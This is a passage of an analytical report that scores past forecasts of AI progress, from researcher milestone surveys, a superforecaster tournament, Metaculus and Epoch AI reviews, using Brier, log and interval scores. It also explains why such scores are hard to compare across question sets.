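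| Years after the survey | Probability she gave | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.76 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Her score improves every year although nothing new happens. A check after ten years would make her forecast look good, even though she was wrong about something a program had done three years before the survey. Analysts should therefore score such milestones at a short horizon, or average the score over every horizon since the survey, as the CRPS does. Her average over the first five years is 0.54.

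These milestones should also be scored separately, because they test knowledge of the present. They do so imperfectly, since a respondent may have read the question more strictly than the judges did. For example, someone could know all about Pluribus and still think that beating professionals isn't the same as winning the World Series of Poker.

Combining the two kinds of milestone gives a misleading score. On Alexander's rulings, each of the eight big misses has a Brier score of at least 0.81. If the 2022 respondents also gave less than 10% to each of the 23 milestones that AI had not reached, their score for all 32 by early 2023 was between 0.20 and 0.28 (this report's calculation). The 2016 researchers scored 0.2125 at about the same date, but they had forecast about 6.5 years ahead. The 2022 respondents had forecast only about six months ahead, and anyone who knew the state of the field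 could have scored close to zero over that period.

### What can be scored from 2023 and 2024?

Very few of the later forecasts can be scored yet. Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October of that year, and the fixed-years framing asked about no period shorter than ten years, so those answers can't be checked until 2033 without a fitted curve. The fixed-probabilities answers include some earlier dates. The combined forecast in Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave at least a 50% chance of several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing site and fine-tuning a large language model, both without human help.

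Both are probably feasible by now. Todd reports that by April 2026, AI could complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a human expert three hours. If both are feasible, the researchers' forecasts for them were somewhat too late, and a forecast of 50% at five years scores about 0.44 at three years, as in the table above. But scoring only these two would repeat the mistake of looking only at early arrivals. A fair three-year score requires judging whether each of the 39 tasks was feasible by then, and most of them also need a forecast curve.

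By the 2023 survey, researchers had already moved their 50% date for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys was a good reason to revise the forecast. Part of the revision may also have been overdue, if the 2022 respondents were as unaware of the labs' progress as their milestone answers suggest.

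The 2024 survey has produced the most striking miss so far. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents it as showing that advanced AI will arrive "sooner than we thought". The survey asked when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, but AI solved one in September 2026. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, list the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, both Millennium Prize problems, among those that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI.

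### One proof, 28 years early

A median of 2054 doesn't say how much of the probability falls in the first two years. Two curves with the same 30-year median give quite different answers for September 2026, 1.75 years after the survey (this report's calculations):

| Curve with a 30-year median | Chance by September 2026 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 4.0% | 0.92 | 3.23 |
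| Gamma with a shape of 2 | 0.4% | 0.99 | 5.41 |

The proof had a one-in-25 chance under the first curve and about a one-in-220 chance under the second. We can't tell from the median alone which curve the researchers believed, and the group's average probability could be higher than either figure if a minority expected a proof soon.

We can still use the early arrival to compare forecasters. A hypothetical rival whose median was five years, with the same chance every year, would have given a 22% chance of a solution by September 2026. That is about five times the first curve's figure and 48 times the second's. Anyone who thought the two forecasts equally credible in 2024 should now favour the rival's by at least five to one.

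That calculation assumes that nobody picked this milestone because it arrived early, but people did. If a survey has 39 independent tasks and each has a 4% chance of arriving this soon, the chance that at least one does is about 79%. The miss is more serious because researchers' 2016 forecast for the Putnam contest was also far too late. Both milestones are in mathematics, so together they are good evidence that researchers underestimated AI in that field, but weak evidence about their forecasts for unrelated tasks such as laundry.

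Todd himself had given a 7% chance to AI solving such a problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Because he stated a probability for a date, his forecast can be scored without a curve. Its Brier score is 0.865 and its log score is 2.66.

### Superforecasters and experts on the same 38 questions

The surveys can't show whether other people would have forecast better, because only researchers answered them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered the same set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the tournament to reward accuracy, which the surveys didn't do.

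By mid-2025, 38 of the existential risk forecasting tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, energy, carbon capture and weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

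A near-tie on 38 questions doesn't prove that the groups were equally good. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a forecaster with substantial noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time even over 50 questions.

On AI, the groups did differ. These are the average probabilities they gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
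|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By this report's calculation, the average log score is 2.60 for the superforecasters and 1.55 for the experts. The gap of 1.04 means that the experts gave what happened about 2.8 times as much probability on a typical question. Both groups were much too slow. (The Olympiad result was no fluke, since Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems got perfect scores in 2026.)

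The experts' advantage may come from general optimism about technology. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about clean energy, where optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 for the superforecasters, and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

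The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Nobody has built such a baseline for the milestone survey. Individual forecasters didn't beat either algorithm. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms, but predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks.

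Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so these short-run scores don't help anyone choose between sceptics and pessimists about the long run.

### Is 0.207 "near chance"?

The forecasting site Metaculus analysed all its AI forecasts and found that the community's predictions clearly beat naive baselines. It was responding to a claim that its performance on yes-or-no AI questions was "near chance". Metaculus said that reaching this conclusion would require either using a small subset of the questions or treating a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip.

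Metaculus is right that its forecasts beat a coin flip, since its Brier score of 0.207 is 17% better than the score from always answering 50%. But that may be too easy a baseline. If fewer than 29% or more than 71% of the questions ended in "yes", answering every question with the hindsight share, meaning the share that ended in "yes", would have beaten 0.207 (this report's calculation). So we need to know that share, as well as the Brier score, to judge whether Metaculus could tell which AI questions were more likely to end in "yes".

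Metaculus also reports that forecasters did better on questions with numerical answers, such as dates and benchmark scores, as measured by the CRPS. The CRPS, like the Brier score, is a proper score.

Alexander describes another comparison, by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, that uses a more demanding baseline. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If it happened $s$ times in $n$ opportunities, the estimate for the next one is

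$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, the site's forecasts beat this rule by an average of 1.25 points. On the 56 questions about AI, they beat it by 0.88. The forecasts therefore seem to add something on AI, though less than on other subjects. As Alexander points out, AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may ask harder questions about it. He says the improvement is only about half as big for AI, but 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. The 1.25 also can't be an average difference in Brier scores as defined here, because that difference can't exceed 1.

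### Close medians and missed revenue

Short-range forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about benchmark scores, and most published reviews compare the median forecast with the result. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey of 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the researchers in the big surveys.

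| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
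| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the last figure in that row may be out of date.)

The median forecasts for the benchmarks look good, but a median can be close to the result because errors in opposite directions cancel. For FrontierMath, where the combined median seems almost perfect, Epoch AI reports that people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model had a median about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% too high.

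The last column tests calibration, since 80% of the intervals should contain the result. By this report's calculation, 77.5% of all 906 intervals did. That is very close, but there were only seven results, and each was used to score more than a hundred intervals.

Calibration of intervals isn't a proper score either, because anyone can do well by making most intervals absurdly wide and a few absurdly narrow. The usual remedy is to penalise width as well as misses. For an 80% interval from $l$ to $u$, the interval score is

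$$(u-l)+10\times(\text{the distance by which the result falls outside})$$

This scoring rule is proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her real 10% and 90% points. Lower scores are better. For the revenue figure, an invented forecast of $12–22 billion scores 94, made up of 10 for its width and 84 for missing the outcome, while an invented forecast of $5–60 billion scores 55. Had revenue been $16 billion, as the median respondent expected, the narrow interval would have scored 10 and the wide one still 55.

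For four other questions, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The persuasion question has no result because OpenAI removed that category, which leaves three to score. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.258 by this report's calculation, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. By the review's count, respondents got two of the three right, which is a more favorable result than the Brier score, but three questions are far too few to conclude anything from that score.

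*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public make forecasts about AI. Todd, who is on the panel, compared several forecasts with events in October 2026 and found most of them too slow. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His prediction was well above the average for every group on the panel, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

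Another panel question was how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. AI had reached three hours by April.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. This ranking is plausible, and the tournament results support the part about superforecasters and experts, but he didn't calculate proper scores. A leader who says something will happen "in six months" hasn't given a probability to score. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that he rates among the most accurate forecasts, can't be scored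 this way either. Its dates were the ones its authors thought most likely, which were earlier than their medians.

Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A median forecast that is two points too low could therefore be a small error or a serious one, depending on how high the score is.

### Why these scores can't be ranked

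Metaculus scored 0.207 and the 2016 researchers scored 0.2125, where lower is better. This gap doesn't show that Metaculus forecast better, because the two question sets differed in content and horizon, and a set of questions with obvious answers gives everyone a low score.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Gina knows the true probability of every event she forecasts, while Hal is always off by ten percentage points. Some questions are easy, with a true probability of 5%, and others are hard, with a true probability of 50%.

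| | Expected Brier score, easy questions | Expected Brier score, hard questions | Share of easy questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 0.048 | 0.250 | 10% | 0.230 |
| Hal | 0.058 | 0.260 | 90% | 0.078 |

Hal is worse on both kinds of question, yet his overall score looks three times as good. Skill scores help a little because they compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions, but some baselines are much easier to beat than others. Converting the tournament's standard deviations into Brier scores would require the underlying forecasts.

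A fair comparison needs two groups to answer the same question at about the same time. The forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark come closest to this. Around the start of 2025, the respondents that Epoch AI studied expected AI to score 40% by the end of that year, which it did. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of the expert panel. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The first group clearly did better on this benchmark, although it had less information.

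This is only one benchmark, and it was in mathematics, where progress was fastest, so bullish forecasters were bound to score well. The next survey's organisers could test whether researchers forecast better or worse than others by giving superforecasters the same milestones, with the same wording and in the same month, and having the same judges assess both groups' forecasts.
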